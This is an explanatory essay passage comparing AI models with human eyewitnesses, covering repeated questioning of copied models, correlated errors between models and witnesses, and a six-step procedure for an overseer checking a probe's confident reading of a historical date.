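### Where models differ from witnesses

The rule that police should test a witness only once doesn't apply to models, because an overseer can copy a model, question it repeatedly and restore it exactly as it was. A bad question affects only the answer to that question, provided each question starts a new conversation and nobody trains the model on the results.

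Repetition can't remove an error that a model makes every time, though. If each run of a model made independent errors 14% of the time, the majority answer from 20 runs would be wrong less than 1% of the time. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) tested repetition by having models vote on behalf of individual people, five times for each person. Claude gave the same vote all five times for more than 99% of people, and Llama did so for 84–90%. Using five runs instead of one did not improve representation for the worst-served group of voters.

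Human witnesses have the advantage of being more independent of each other than language models are. Two people who watch a crash from opposite pavements each see it for themselves, while two models may have been trained on the same web page about it.

Even witnesses lose this advantage if they all go through the same unfair procedure, as happened with the photographs of Uriah Courtney. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) calculated the effect in *Too good to be true*. In their example, a witness at a fair line-up picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. One line-up in 100 is biased, and each witness who sees it picks the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty. If the suspect is beforehand as likely to be guilty as innocent, three unanimous witnesses raise the probability of guilt to about 94%. With ten, the probability is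 only about 59%, because ten unanimous picks are more likely to come from a biased line-up than from a fair one.

Gunn and colleagues could treat unanimity among witnesses as a warning because even good witnesses often fail to pick the culprit. Models give the same answers about most well-known facts because those facts are true, so agreement between models is a much weaker sign of a problem.

### What to do with a confident reading

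Suppose a probe gives "the Wenlow Bridge opened in 1937" a score of 0.98, and something important depends on the date. An overseer could take the following steps. Most have some supporting evidence, but the full sequence is untested.

1. Check that the reading comes from the model. Run the reading tool without the activations or with random labels, and test it on falsehoods that the model is known to accept. If it fails, discard the reading.
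2. Question the model in many ways. Vary the wording, let it reason, and ask about related facts such as the bridge's age when the flood came. If the answers conflict, treat the date as unsettled. If they agree, conclude only that the model consistently uses 1937.
3. Ask any earlier copies. If one of them gives a different date, look for the documents that changed it, and don't assume that the older answer is the right one.
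4. Trace the date to its sources and count the origins. A dozen pages that copy one newspaper count once, and so do several models that learned from those pages.
5. Look for evidence that doesn't descend from any of those sources, such as council minutes, a dated photograph or the foundation stone. Decide in advance what would count against 1937. If the evidence agrees with the model, report the date along with that evidence. If it disagrees, find a third source before choosing.
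6. If there is no such evidence, or the sources still conflict, report that the truth is unavailable.

The sixth step applies however high the probe's score is, because the score doesn't measure whether the documents were right. The overseer can still report that the model stores 1937, that every source found so far copies one local newspaper, and that nobody has checked the newspaper's date. If the decision can wait, somebody can read the foundation stone. If it can't, the decision-makers should choose a course that would be acceptable whether the bridge opened in 1934, 1937 or some other year.
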